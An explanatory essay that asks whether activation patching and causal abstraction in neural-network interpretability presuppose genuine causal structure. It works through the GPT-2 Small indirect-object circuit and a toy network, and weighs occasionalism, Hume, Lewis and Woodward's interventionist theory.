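# Whether causal abstraction and activation patching presuppose genuine causal structure in networks

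## What do activation patching and causal abstraction do, and what is being asked of them?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, use activation patching and causal abstraction to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of the numbers it computes along the way with numbers from a run on another input, and looks at how the output changes. In causal abstraction, the experimenter compares the network with a simpler algorithm by making matching changes inside both and checking whether the results agree.

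People who use these methods describe their results in causal terms. If overwriting a component changes the output, they report that the component helps to cause the behaviour. They contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a concept off the network's internal numbers. A probe can succeed even if nothing later in the network uses the information it reads, so probing reveals correlations and cannot establish causal links, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) points out. Some claims for patching go much further. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it permits "definitive causal claims" and can lead to "rigorous causal proof". *Position* (2026) lists assumptions behind such claims and asks researchers to disclose them.

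Philosophers disagree about what it takes for one thing to cause another, and it isn't obvious which of their notions a number inside a computer program could satisfy. So the question is what users of these methods have to assume about a network when they call its internal parts causes, and whether the experiments support that assumption.

### A network as a causal model

A neural network is a function that works in many steps. The input arrives as a list of numbers. Each layer takes numbers from earlier layers, combines them using weights that training has already settled, applies some simple further function and hands the results on. One complete trip from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations. Once the weights and the input are fixed, so is every activation. (When a chatbot gives different answers to the same question,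 the randomness usually comes in after the forward pass, when a program picks a word using the output scores.)

One can draw a network's computation as a graph, called the computation graph. It has a node for each activation or group of activations, and an arrow from one node to another wherever the second is computed using the first.

A structural causal model has a very similar shape. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that gives its value from the values of certain others, its parents. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network in this form:

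H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

Here X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Writing the network this way changes only the notation. This is standard in the field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), for example, treats a network together with a distribution of inputs as defining a structural causal model whose causal graph is the computation graph.

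The notation is causal because it comes with an operation, intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual parents. The experimenter replaces that variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function alone. For example, setting H1 to some value h cuts H1 off from X, while f2 and f3 still compute H2 and Y from whatever inputs they now receive. Intervening on a network takes a few lines of code, whereas intervening on a physical system can be very hard to do cleanly.

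The arrows also have a precise definition in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025). An arrow runs from one variable to another, making the first a parent of the second, if and only if there is some way of fixing all the remaining variables such that changing the first changes what the second variable's function returns. The definition doesn't mention forces, processes or powers.

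Epidemiologists and economists have to infer their causal graphs from data. A network's graph can be read off its code, and Geiger and colleagues accept that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts". But there are far too many of these facts for anyone to understand, so researchers patch activations to find out which few matter for a given behaviour, and whether some shorter description of them is accurate. Any calculation that proceeds in steps, including long division on paper, can be written as a structural causal model, so being able to write one for a network doesn't settle whether its intermediate results are causes of its output.

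### Patching GPT-2 Small

In the best-known circuit study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 Small performs a task called indirect object identification. This language model, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Its 12 layers read from these lists and add to them. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which assign weights to earlier positions and bring information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. At the last position, the network turns the final list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Wang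 and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To do the task, it is enough to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues argued that groups of attention heads do something like this. In their account, Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from John. Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name.

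The evidence for the S-Inhibition Heads includes a clean instance of activation patching. The steps are much the same in any such experiment, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe of this form:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in some respect of interest. Here the base sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The source sentence has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", which makes "John" the right answer.
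2. Choose the activations to overwrite, in this case the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads.
3. Run the network on the source sentence and save those activations.
4. Run the network on the base sentence, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones. Every later step computes as usual from what it receives.
5. Compare the output with that of the unaltered base run.

Wang and colleagues did this over many sentences. The logit difference, always the logit for the base sentence's correct name minus the logit for the incorrect one, fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The altered network favoured "John" almost as strongly as the original had favoured "Mary", although the input still read "John gave".

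They also used other source sentences, chosen to separate two things the heads might be passing on: which name is repeated, and where that name first appears in the sentence. The sentences below show the pattern for the Mary and John example.

| Names in the source sentence | Place of the repeated name | Identity of the repeated name | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | as in base | as in base | 3.55 |
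| Alice and Bob … Bob | as in base | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | as in base | the other name | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | swapped | as in base | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | swapped | unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | swapped | the other name | −3.16 |

Place matters more than identity. The formula 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T fits the six results quite well, with an average error of 7% of the unaltered score. P is 1 if the place is as in the base sentence and −1 if it is swapped, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the same name, an unrelated name or the other name. The experimenters separated the two contributions by giving the heads one sentence's information while the rest of the network processed another. Watching the network on ordinary sentences could not have separated them this neatly.

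The table also shows how much a patching result depends on the choice of source. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between two inputs. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the leaders, but it will miss components that encode only that the answer should be a country, since their activations are the same in both runs.

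Experimenters often call one of the inputs clean (the network does the task on it) and the other corrupted. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two directions can give different answers. To report the first kind of result, Asiaee uses a recovery score:

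(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

The score is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour and 1 means it restored all of it.

The terms for the two runs vary by author. Heimersheim and Nanda call the altered run the destination, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses "base run" for the run that supplies the inserted value. In this report, the base run is always the one the experimenter alters, and the source run is the one that supplies the value.

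Ablation is cruder than activation patching. It removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from other inputs. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lose the information about which name is repeated. They replaced the activations of all heads outside their 26-head circuit in this way and left the network's other kinds of component unchanged. The circuit still produced 87% of the full logit difference. Removing the Name Mover Heads from the whole network reduced the logit difference by only about 5%, because other heads compensated.

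Researchers have since moved on to other tasks and models. For example, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark for such methods with four tasks and five models. Researchers still use the old circuit as a test case. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published heads as its reference circuit, and Asiaee also uses the task.

### An example small enough to check by hand

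In GPT-2 Small nobody can follow every number. The following network has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, two hidden activations and one output:

h1 = a + b

h2 = a − b

y = h1 + h2

Adding the first two lines gives y = 2a, whatever b is. There are only four ordinary runs.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
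| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, patching h1 sets it to 2, its value in the source run. Since h2 does not depend on h1, it keeps its base value of 1. The patched output is therefore 2 + 1 = 3.

The base and the source differ only in b, which never affects y on ordinary runs, so both unpatched outputs are 2. Yet patching h1 from the source into the base changes the output to 3, a value no ordinary run gives. This happens because b enters h1 with a plus sign and h2 with a minus sign. The two contributions normally cancel, but the patch carries over only the one through h1. Patching h1 and h2 together restores the cancellation, and y is 2 again.

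The opposite can happen as well. Keep (1, 0) as the base and use (0, 1) as the source. Now the two ordinary outputs do differ, 2 against 0. But h1 is 1 in both runs, so patching it does nothing. Patching h1 thus has an effect for a pair of inputs with the same output and no effect for a pair with different outputs. (For the first pair a recovery score can't even be computed, because its denominator is zero.)

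The 3 could be a discovery about the network or an artefact of the experiment. It looks like a discovery because, by the definition of a parent given above, h1 is a parent of y and b is a parent of h1, and the patch has exposed a dependence that cancellation hides on every ordinary run. It looks like an artefact because the patch put the network in a state that it never otherwise enters. In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, the speaker considers it crucial that interchange interventions insert values that a representation actually takes on for some input. Both values here meet that condition, since h1 is 2 on one ordinary run and h2 is 1 on another, but they never occur together on an ordinary run. Someone who wants to know how this network gets from a = 1 to y = 2 may reasonably doubt that its behaviour under that combination is part of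 the answer.

Nobody in this dispute has the arithmetic wrong. They disagree about what a causal claim about h1 is supposed to be a claim about.

### What causal abstraction adds

A successful patch identifies activations that matter for a behaviour, but doesn't by itself show what they stand for or what procedure they are part of. In causal abstraction, the experimenter writes a guess at the procedure as a small, separate causal model, then adds an alignment map that specifies which network states count as which values of the model's variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. They built a small network by hand to do the task this way, with four neurons aligned to the result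 for the first pair and four to the result for the second.

The test is to set a variable of the algorithm and the aligned neurons of the network to the values they would have had on another input. This is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where only the second pair matches, so the answer is again False. If we keep the algorithm's result for the first pair from the base and take its result for the second pair from the source, it has two matches and returns True, which it does for neither input alone. When Geiger and colleagues overwrite the corresponding four neurons, the network also returns True. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm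 agree. This is a much harder test than agreement on ordinary inputs, which any other correct method of doing the task would pass. Agreement is perfect for this hand-built network, but in trained networks researchers have to search for an alignment, and the agreement may be only partial.

### Three meanings of "genuine causal structure"

Suppose that a patch has a large effect, or that an algorithm matches a network under every intervention anyone has tried. Whether the experimenter has found genuine causal structure depends on what "genuine causal structure" means, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

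On the most modest account, difference-making, one variable causes another if changing the first would change the second. Geiger and colleagues put this into their definition of a parent, and James Woodward's interventionist theory is the best-known philosophical account along these lines. Difference-making is also what patching most directly tests. In the small network, overwriting h1 changed y. But changing b alone never changes y, even though changing b can change h1 and changing h1 can change y. Anyone making a difference-making claim therefore has to specify which changes count and what stays fixed. They also have to decide whether a difference that appears only in combinations no input produces has any bearing on the runs that do occur.

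Production is a more demanding notion, on which a cause brings about its effect through a process or power that connects them, as a flame heats the pan above it. Interpretability researchers sometimes write as if they were looking for causes in this sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the explanations the field seeks as ones that identify "the causal processes that produce phenomena". One might well hold that b helps produce y in the small network without making any difference to it. On every run, the value of b goes into both sums and both sums go into y, so an unbroken chain of steps connects b to y even though the contributions cancel. It is harder to say whether h1 produces anything at all, since its value is a number and numbers don't exert forces. Inside the machine, electrical states of a chip bring about other electrical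 states, and the same network can run on very different chips. The activation may be a cause in its own right, or it may only be a convenient description of hardware states that do all the producing.

The strongest meaning is necessary connection, in which the effect could not fail to follow from the cause. The arithmetic a network computes does not establish such a connection in the hardware, though it can seem to. If h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, their sum must be 2, but a faulty chip can hold those values and still store 3 for y. The occasionalists, who held that only God acts, and later David Hume doubted that anything in nature compels one physical state to follow another. If they were right, there is no such compulsion in a computer either, and it is an open question whether an experimenter who patches h1 and reports that it caused the change in y has said anything false.

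## What did the occasionalists and Hume deny, and does patching need it?

Al-Ash'ari (873–935), who founded one of the main schools of Muslim theology, held that God creates the qualities of every body anew at each moment, and that nothing in one moment affects the next. On this view, a ball that seems to roll across a field really moves in tiny leaps, because God creates it at one place after another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali* explains. This was the earliest worked-out form of occasionalism. Its best-known arguments come from a later member of the school, al-Ghazali, who died in 1111.

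### Fire, cotton and the will of God

The arguments are in the seventeenth discussion of al-Ghazali's *Incoherence of the Philosophers*, which Sabih Ahmad Kamali translated in 1963. The philosophers of the title were Aristotelians, above all Avicenna. They held that when fire touches dry cotton, their natures make burning inevitable. Al-Ghazali objected that this would rule out miracles, such as Abraham's survival in the fire.

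Al-Ghazali's main argument starts from the fact that fire touching cotton and the cotton burning are two different things. Someone who affirms that fire touched the cotton has not yet affirmed that the cotton burned. We can therefore suppose, without contradiction, that the cotton touches fire and doesn't burn, or that it turns to ash with no fire near it. Al-Ghazali counts only contradictions as impossible, and he thinks God can do anything that isn't impossible, so he concludes that contact with fire does not necessitate burning.

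An Aristotelian can answer that the power to burn cotton is part of what fire is, so "fire touched dry cotton and nothing burned" is a contradiction after all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism* points out, al-Ghazali needs a concept of fire that leaves out its causal powers. Much of the dispute is about whether he is entitled to that concept.

Al-Ghazali also argues that nobody has ever observed fire causing anything, because observation "only shows that one is with the other, not that it is by it". He gives the example of a blind man who has never heard of night and day and who recovers his sight. The man sees colours whenever his eyes are open, so he concludes that opening his eyes makes him see them. After sunset he discovers that the sun also played a part. He could not have found this out if the sun had never set, and al-Ghazali suggests that ordinary events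 may also depend on causes that never stop acting.

An opponent objects to al-Ghazali that if nothing in nature is necessary, a man who left a book at home ought to worry that it has turned into a horse and is fouling his library. Al-Ghazali accepts that this is possible but says we know it won't happen. God acts by a settled custom (Kamali's word is "the Norm"), and its repetition fixes in our minds the expectation that it will continue. On this view, nature is regular because God decided it would be, and he could have decided otherwise.

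As an alternative, al-Ghazali suggests that fire may have a nature of its own and that miracles may come about through undiscovered natural causes, much as asbestos protects a man sitting in a furnace. Scholars disagree about whether he was an occasionalist. According to the encyclopedia's entry on al-Ghazali, he thought that neither observation nor revelation could settle whether God burns the cotton directly or through the fire, and he left the question open for the rest of his life.

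In *The Search for Truth* (1674–75; book 6, part 2, chapter 3), the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche defines a true cause as one such that "the mind perceives a necessary connection between it and its effect". He finds this connection only between the will of an all-powerful being and what it wills, since it would be a contradiction for such a being to will something that did not happen. But there is no contradiction in a man willing his arm to rise and the arm not moving. Malebranche concludes that God is the only true cause. Everything else we call a cause, including the human will, is a "natural" or "occasional" cause, an event on the occasion of which God produces another. God does this by general laws, such as the law that pain follows the prick of a pin.

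In an example that bears closely on experiments, Malebranche supposes that God punishes certain demons by always doing the opposite of what they will. When a demon wills a body to move left, the body moves right. The demon has no power to move the body right, yet the body moves right only because the demon willed it to move left. The demon's will therefore makes a difference to what happens without having any power.

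Even if only God's will is irresistible, other things may still be causes. The encyclopedia's entry on occasionalism gives the example of a father who can push a door shut against his five-year-old son. The father's ability to overpower the boy doesn't show that the boy does nothing when he later opens the door with his father's help. To get from "creatures can be overruled" to "creatures cause nothing", Malebranche has to assume that causing is the same as necessitating, and he includes that assumption in his definition of a cause.

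### Hume's search for the missing impression

David Hume kept much of this but left out God. According to Chamberlain (2021), in *The Most Dangerous Error*, scholars widely agree that Malebranche anticipated Hume's position. But Hume's argument is about what we can mean by "power" or "necessary connection". In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, section VII of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he starts from the principle that every idea copies some impression, something we have sensed or felt. So to find out what the idea of necessary connection amounts to, we have to find the impression it came from.

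Hume looks first at billiard balls. We see one ball strike another and the second ball move, and we perceive nothing further. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he lists what he can find in any single case of cause and effect: the two are next to each other in space and time, and the cause comes first. He then looks inward, since we might seem to feel our own power when we move our limbs. But a man who has just lost the use of a leg often tries to move it, and he is as conscious of commanding it as a healthy man is, even though it doesn't move. So what the healthy man is conscious of can't be a power to move his leg.

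Hume objects that appealing to God doesn't help, because we have no impression of God's power either. If our ignorance of how bodies act on each other were a reason to deny that they do, our ignorance of how God acts on them would also be a reason to deny that God does. Hume thinks the occasionalists "are got into fairy land", far beyond anything experience could check.

When we have seen many similar collisions, each is just like the last. The only change is in us, because when we see the first ball strike, the mind now passes by habit to the thought of the second ball moving. For Hume, this felt transition is the impression he was looking for. He then defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He also defines it in terms of the mind, as an object followed by another, whose appearance always makes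 us think of that other.

Hume adds a gloss to his definition in terms of similar objects: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He introduces it with "in other words", but it is a different claim. In the small network from earlier, h1 = a + b, h2 = a − b and y = h1 + h2. On its four ordinary runs, y is 2 whenever h1 is 2, which fits Hume's definition. Yet y is also 2 on the run with inputs (1, 0), where h1 is 1. We can't learn from a record of the four runs what y would have been on the run with inputs (1, 1) if h1 alone had been different. To find out, we have to patch h1 to 1 and leave h2 at 0, and then y is 1. Modern interventionist theories of causation are much closer to the gloss, which is about what would have happened on a particular occasion, than to the definition.

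Hume's readers disagree about how much he meant to deny. He writes that the force that drives the world is "entirely concealed from us", which sounds as if he thought there was one. The contemporary philosopher Galen Strawson reads Hume as believing in hidden powers and denying only that we could understand them. The Humean view, that there are no necessary connections between distinct events, may go further than Hume did.

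Its most influential modern defender was David Lewis (1941–2001). *Humean Supervenience* (Loewer 1996) quotes his statement that the world consists of "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". On this view, nothing in one part of the mosaic compels anything in another. Lewis still tried to locate laws, counterfactual dependence and causation within the mosaic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*.

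For Lewis, the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever summary of everything that ever happens best combines simplicity with informativeness. To judge whether the window would have broken without the throw, we consider possible worlds where nobody throws the stone and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible, both in their particular facts and in their conformity to our laws. If the window stays whole in the closest of these worlds, it wouldn't have broken. Lewis could therefore accept Hume's gloss without accepting any tie between the throw and the breakage.

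### Could a patch tell these views apart?

Here is an argument that activation patching has no stake in any of this.

1. An experimenter who reports a patching result claims that whenever anyone sets a certain activation to v, the output is w.
2. The occasionalist, the Humean and the believer in powers (who thinks that fire and computer chips have powers of their own to bring about effects) all predict the same output.
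3. So no patching result supports one of these views over another, and patching does not presuppose necessary connection.
4. What patching does need is that the pattern holds in cases nobody has tried, and whether we may assume that is Hume's problem of induction.

I­n broad terms this seems right, but none of it is quite right as it stands.

The claim about v and w leaves out the base input. Setting h1 to 2 in the small network gives outputs of 2, 1, 3 and 2 for the base inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively. The experimenter therefore has to generalise that whenever the network processes this base input with this activation at v, the output is w. To say that the patch changed the output, the experimenter also needs to know what the output would have been without it. Nobody can run the same physical event both with and without the patch, so the experimenter runs the program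 twice and treats the unpatched run as showing what would have happened in the patched one if the activation had kept its usual value.

A patching result involves a counterfactual, which believers in causal powers, Humeans and occasionalists can all accept. Lewis, a Humean, explains counterfactuals by similarity between possible worlds, without appealing to powers. Malebranche's God acts by general laws, and those laws cover what He would have done on a different occasion as well as what He did on this one.

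However, "predict" is too strong a word for what these views do. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell to −3.16. Nobody could have derived that figure from the existence of God, powers or a Humean mosaic. The occasionalist has to learn God's custom from experiments, and the believer in powers has to learn which powers exist the same way. Each then adds an account of what produces the observed pattern.

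The encyclopedia's entry on al-Ghazali says that if God never breaks His custom, an occasionalist universe is indistinguishable from one in which created things act as secondary causes. The accounts could differ in what we observe if He sometimes did break it, but even a break would be hard to use as evidence. Suppose one day the same patch gave +3 for no reason anyone could discover. The occasionalist could call it a miracle, the believer in powers could say that God or a stray particle had interfered with the chip, and a Humean could conclude that the old pattern had an exception.

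The design of the method gives another reason to expect neutrality. As Heimersheim and Nanda stressed, patching traces only what differs between runs. God's general will, the powers of silicon and the laws of nature are the same in the base, source and patched runs, so no choice of source input would reveal them.

Patching doesn't presuppose necessary connection, because no step, from choosing the two inputs to comparing the outputs, requires the premise that the output *had* to follow. We have to examine the procedure to establish this, since a method can rely on something that its own results can't test, as every experiment relies on the future resembling the past. Overwriting a number need not be an exercise of power, even if it looks like one, as Malebranche's demons show. A demon whose keyboard always stored 1 when it typed 2, and 2 when it typed 1, could learn to patch activations as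 well as anyone, because it needs only a reliable difference between what happens when it presses one key and what happens when it presses another.

Malebranche can therefore accept an experimenter's claim that h1 caused the change in y, provided that "caused" means natural cause. Hume can accept it under his own definitions if the pattern is constant. On these views, the claim is false only if the experimenter also means that the output had to change.

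### Would a stable pattern be a coincidence?

Believers in necessity have a good reply. Even if every view can accommodate the results, some views may make them more probable than others. D. M. Armstrong argued that a law is a relation between properties, in which having one necessitates having the other, and that this explains why everything with the first also has the second. Strawson has similarly argued that if nothing lies behind the regularity of the world, it is an outrageous run of luck.

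To apply the argument to patching, suppose that an experimenter repeats a patch 20 times and the network favours "John" over "Mary" every time. A necessary tie between the patch and the output would guarantee this result. If nothing connects them, and each run could equally well have gone either way, the probability of 20 Johns is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The results would then be strong evidence for the tie.

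A Humean should reject the calculation because it treats the runs as independent coin tosses. Denying necessary connections between events is not the same as saying that events are random. On Lewis's view, facts about chance are part of the best summary of the mosaic. If the patch always yields "John", the best summary does not describe the runs as coin tosses.

This answer leaves the Humean with a difficulty about how probable an orderly mosaic should have seemed before anyone looked. If every possible sequence of outcomes was equally probable, order was very improbable, and past order would be no guide to the next run. Exactly two sequences of 21 outcomes begin with 20 Johns, one ending in "John" and the other in "Mary", and they would be equally probable. A Humean who wants to learn from experience therefore has to give orderly sequences a higher prior probability than disorderly ones,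 and the doctrine of the mosaic alone doesn't justify doing so.

But someone who believes in necessary ties also has to favour one hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A necessary tie that lapses at midnight tonight would make the 20 observed Johns exactly as certain as a permanent tie would, so the observations give no reason to prefer the permanent one. The philosopher Helen Beebee has pressed this objection against the claim that necessary connections solve the problem of induction. Hume argued similarly in the *Enquiry* that the secret powers of things might change while their appearance stayed the same. Anyone who thinks the permanent tie more probable is relying on a preference for stability, and a Humean can likewise prefer stable mosaics.

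Philosophers also disagree about whether the tie explains the pattern, and neither side has persuaded the other. Lewis complained that calling a relation "necessitation" doesn't enable it to necessitate anything, any more than being named Armstrong gives a man strong arms. Armstrong's defenders can say that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that it's better to stop at something that would account for the pattern than at the pattern itself.

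None of this makes patching depend on necessary connections. If the coincidence argument works, it also works for sunrises and boiling kettles, so people who believe in necessary connections had all the evidence they needed before anyone built a neural network. The neutrality claim needs only a small amendment to say that a patching result supports necessary connections no more than any other regularity does.

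### From tested to untested interventions

Hume thought that one experiment, however accurate, never entitles us to a general rule. Wang and colleagues patched many sentences, but they built them from templates and left vastly more untested. A claim about the untested sentences needs some further justification.

Part of the answer depends on Hume's distinction between relations of ideas and matters of fact, which he draws at the start of section IV of the *Enquiry*, *Sceptical doubts about the operations of the understanding*. Thought alone can establish truths about relations of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty. We can learn matters of fact, such as whether fire will burn the next piece of cotton, only from experience.

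Given the weights and inputs, the result of a patch on the mathematical network is a relation of ideas. For the small network, the output after patching h1 is the source's h1 plus the base's h2. The patch changes the output in 10 of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of base and source, because in the other 6 the two inputs give the same h1. Anyone can verify this by hand, and no future event could make it false.

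The same holds in principle for GPT-2 Small, whose weights already determine the result of every possible patch. In practice nobody can compute all these results, because the model's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10^70 strings of just 15 tokens. So researchers have to generalise from a sample, and an untested sentence may differ from the tested ones in some unnoticed way that affects the result. A mathematician who has checked a conjecture for the first million whole numbers is in much the same position. Hume raised a slightly different problem. He worried that the course of nature might change, so that similar causes would no longer have similar effects, but the arithmetic that determines a patch's result cannot change in this way.

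This counts heavily against the idea that necessary connection is what generalisation from patching needs. The activations and the output, as numbers in a calculation, already stand in the strongest necessary relation there is. But we can be certain that each output follows from its inputs with mathematical necessity and still have no idea whether the S-Inhibition Heads behave the same way on sentences with three names, or in French.

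Random sampling helps an experimenter generalize to the collection sampled. If an experimenter draws 300 base–source pairs at random from a specified collection and the predicted effect appears in every one, then with 95% confidence it fails in no more than about 1% of the collection. This inference assumes that the draws are random and that the network's function stays the same. To extend the result to sentences outside the collection, the experimenter needs some reason to think they are like those inside it in the relevant respects, and more repetitions of the old template won't provide one.

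### What fixed weights and reliable chips explain

Hume's own problem returns when we ask whether the machine will do the arithmetic. A patch that gave −3.16 on Monday will almost certainly give −3.16 on Tuesday. The ordinary explanation is that training is over, so the same program reads the same stored weights. Brains differ because they learn and tire between trials.

But this explanation relies on other patterns. Memory cells have to keep their charge, and transistors have to keep switching as they did before. A stray particle can sometimes break these patterns by flipping a stored bit, which is why many servers use memory that detects and corrects such errors. Chip arithmetic is also inexact. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, so hardware that adds the same numbers in another order can produce slightly different logits from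 the same patch.

Engineers can explain why transistors are as reliable as they are, and physicists can explain that in terms of more general laws about electrons in silicon. These are real explanations. Someone who knows them can say when the pattern is likely to fail, for example under heat or radiation, which a bare list of past successes would not reveal. Still, at some point the explanations run out. Al-Ghazali would put God's custom there and Armstrong a relation of necessitation, while Lewis would say that the most general patterns have nothing further behind them. Fixed weights and reliable chips move the question down to that level without answering it. (It would be a mistake to cast the processor as God in this story, since it is one more created thing whose power to necessitate anything al-Ghazali and Hume would also doubt.)

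An experimenter doesn't have to pursue the question that far. In practice, they can reasonably expect the same result again if the weights, software and numerical precision are the same and the hardware passes its tests, all of which people can check. If someone trains the model further, the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that an old patching result still holds, because the new weights define a different function.

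## What does the interventionist theory of causation commit an experimenter to?

A patching result is a claim about what a network's output would be if some activation had a different value. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward built a general theory of causation on claims of this kind, and interpretability researchers have adopted it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use it to explain why interventions can reveal a network's mechanisms when correlations can't. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard base causal abstraction on a broadly interventionist view of explanation.

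### What Woodward means by a cause

For Woodward, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. Because causes can cancel each other out, he distinguishes several kinds:

- X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y.
- X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed.
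- X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while we hold the variables off that chain fixed.

In the small network from earlier, h1 = a + b, h2 = a − b and y = h1 + h2. Since y always equals 2a, b is not a total cause of y. But suppose a is 1 and we hold h2 at 1. Changing b from 0 to 1 then raises h1 from 1 to 2 and y from 2 to 3, so b is a contributing cause of y along the route through h1. On Woodward's theory, this output of 3, which earlier looked like a possible artefact, is good evidence that b contributes to y through h1 but no evidence that b is a total cause of y.

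These definitions depend on which variables the model includes. The variable b does not cause y in any of the three senses in a model containing only a, b and y.

A causal claim must also specify a change and a background. For a deterministic system, Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, defines the effect of changing X as the difference between the values of Y under two settings of X in the same circumstances. A patch measures this difference, with the base input supplying the circumstances. For the base input (1, 0), changing h1 from 1 to 2 has an effect of 3 − 2 = 1. In this network, that change has the same effect for every base input, but in a nonlinear network such as GPT-2 Small, the effect of a change generally depends on the base input.

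"Removing h1" is ambiguous unless we say what value replaces it. On the base input (1, 0), replacing h1 with zero lowers the output from 2 to 1. Replacing it with its average over the four ordinary runs, which is 1, changes nothing, and replacing it with its value from (1, 1) raises the output to 3. Some epidemiologists object similarly to the claim that obesity shortens life, because there are many ways to change someone's weight and they may affect health differently.

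### Does a patch meet the conditions?

Not every way of changing X tells us what X causes. In *Making Things Happen*, an intervention on X with respect to Y has to meet four conditions:

1. It causes X to take some value.
2. It overrides everything else that normally affects X.
3. It affects Y, if at all, only by a route that goes through X.
4. It is independent of any other causes of Y that act by routes bypassing X.

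When a line of code replaces one number with another, it sets the activation and overrides its usual causes by construction. A bug can prevent this, for example if the program alters a copy of the activation and later layers read the original. Some experimenters break the second condition on purpose by adding a fixed list of numbers to an activation instead of replacing it, so the activation still depends on its parents. The encyclopedia's entry calls this a soft intervention and compares it to giving randomly chosen people extra income on top of their wages. It can still reveal causes, as long as whatever is added is unrelated to the usual causes of X.

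An intervention on X must affect Y only through X. This holds by construction if X is the activation itself, because the code overwrites only that activation. It can fail if X is what the experimenter takes the activation to represent. A drug trial has the same problem when taking a pill makes patients feel better but the drug itself does nothing. In GPT-2 Small, the S-Inhibition Heads passed on both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and position mattered more. An experimenter who swapped both and attributed the whole effect to the name's identity would be wrong about most of it.

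Independence is the easiest condition to violate without noticing, because experimenters usually choose a source that matches the base. Suppose someone sets h1 to 2 whenever the base input is (0, 1), and to 0 whenever it is (1, 0). Since h2 is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, the output is 1 both times, and h1 seems to make no difference. Comparing each patched run with the unpatched run on the same input corrects this mistake, because it shows that the patch raised the output from 0 to 1 for the first input and lowered it from 2 to 1 for the second.

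The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Y's other causes must keep their values, except for those between X and Y. A forward pass guarantees this if nothing else about the run changes, since overwriting h1 can't alter h2. The guarantee fails if the experimenter leaves on dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. Woodward's theory therefore allows a patch to combine h1 = 2 with h2 = 1, although no ordinary run does. With (1, 0) as the base, the theory requires h2 to stay at 1. Anyone who thinks such combinations tell us little about ordinary runs needs a different argument.

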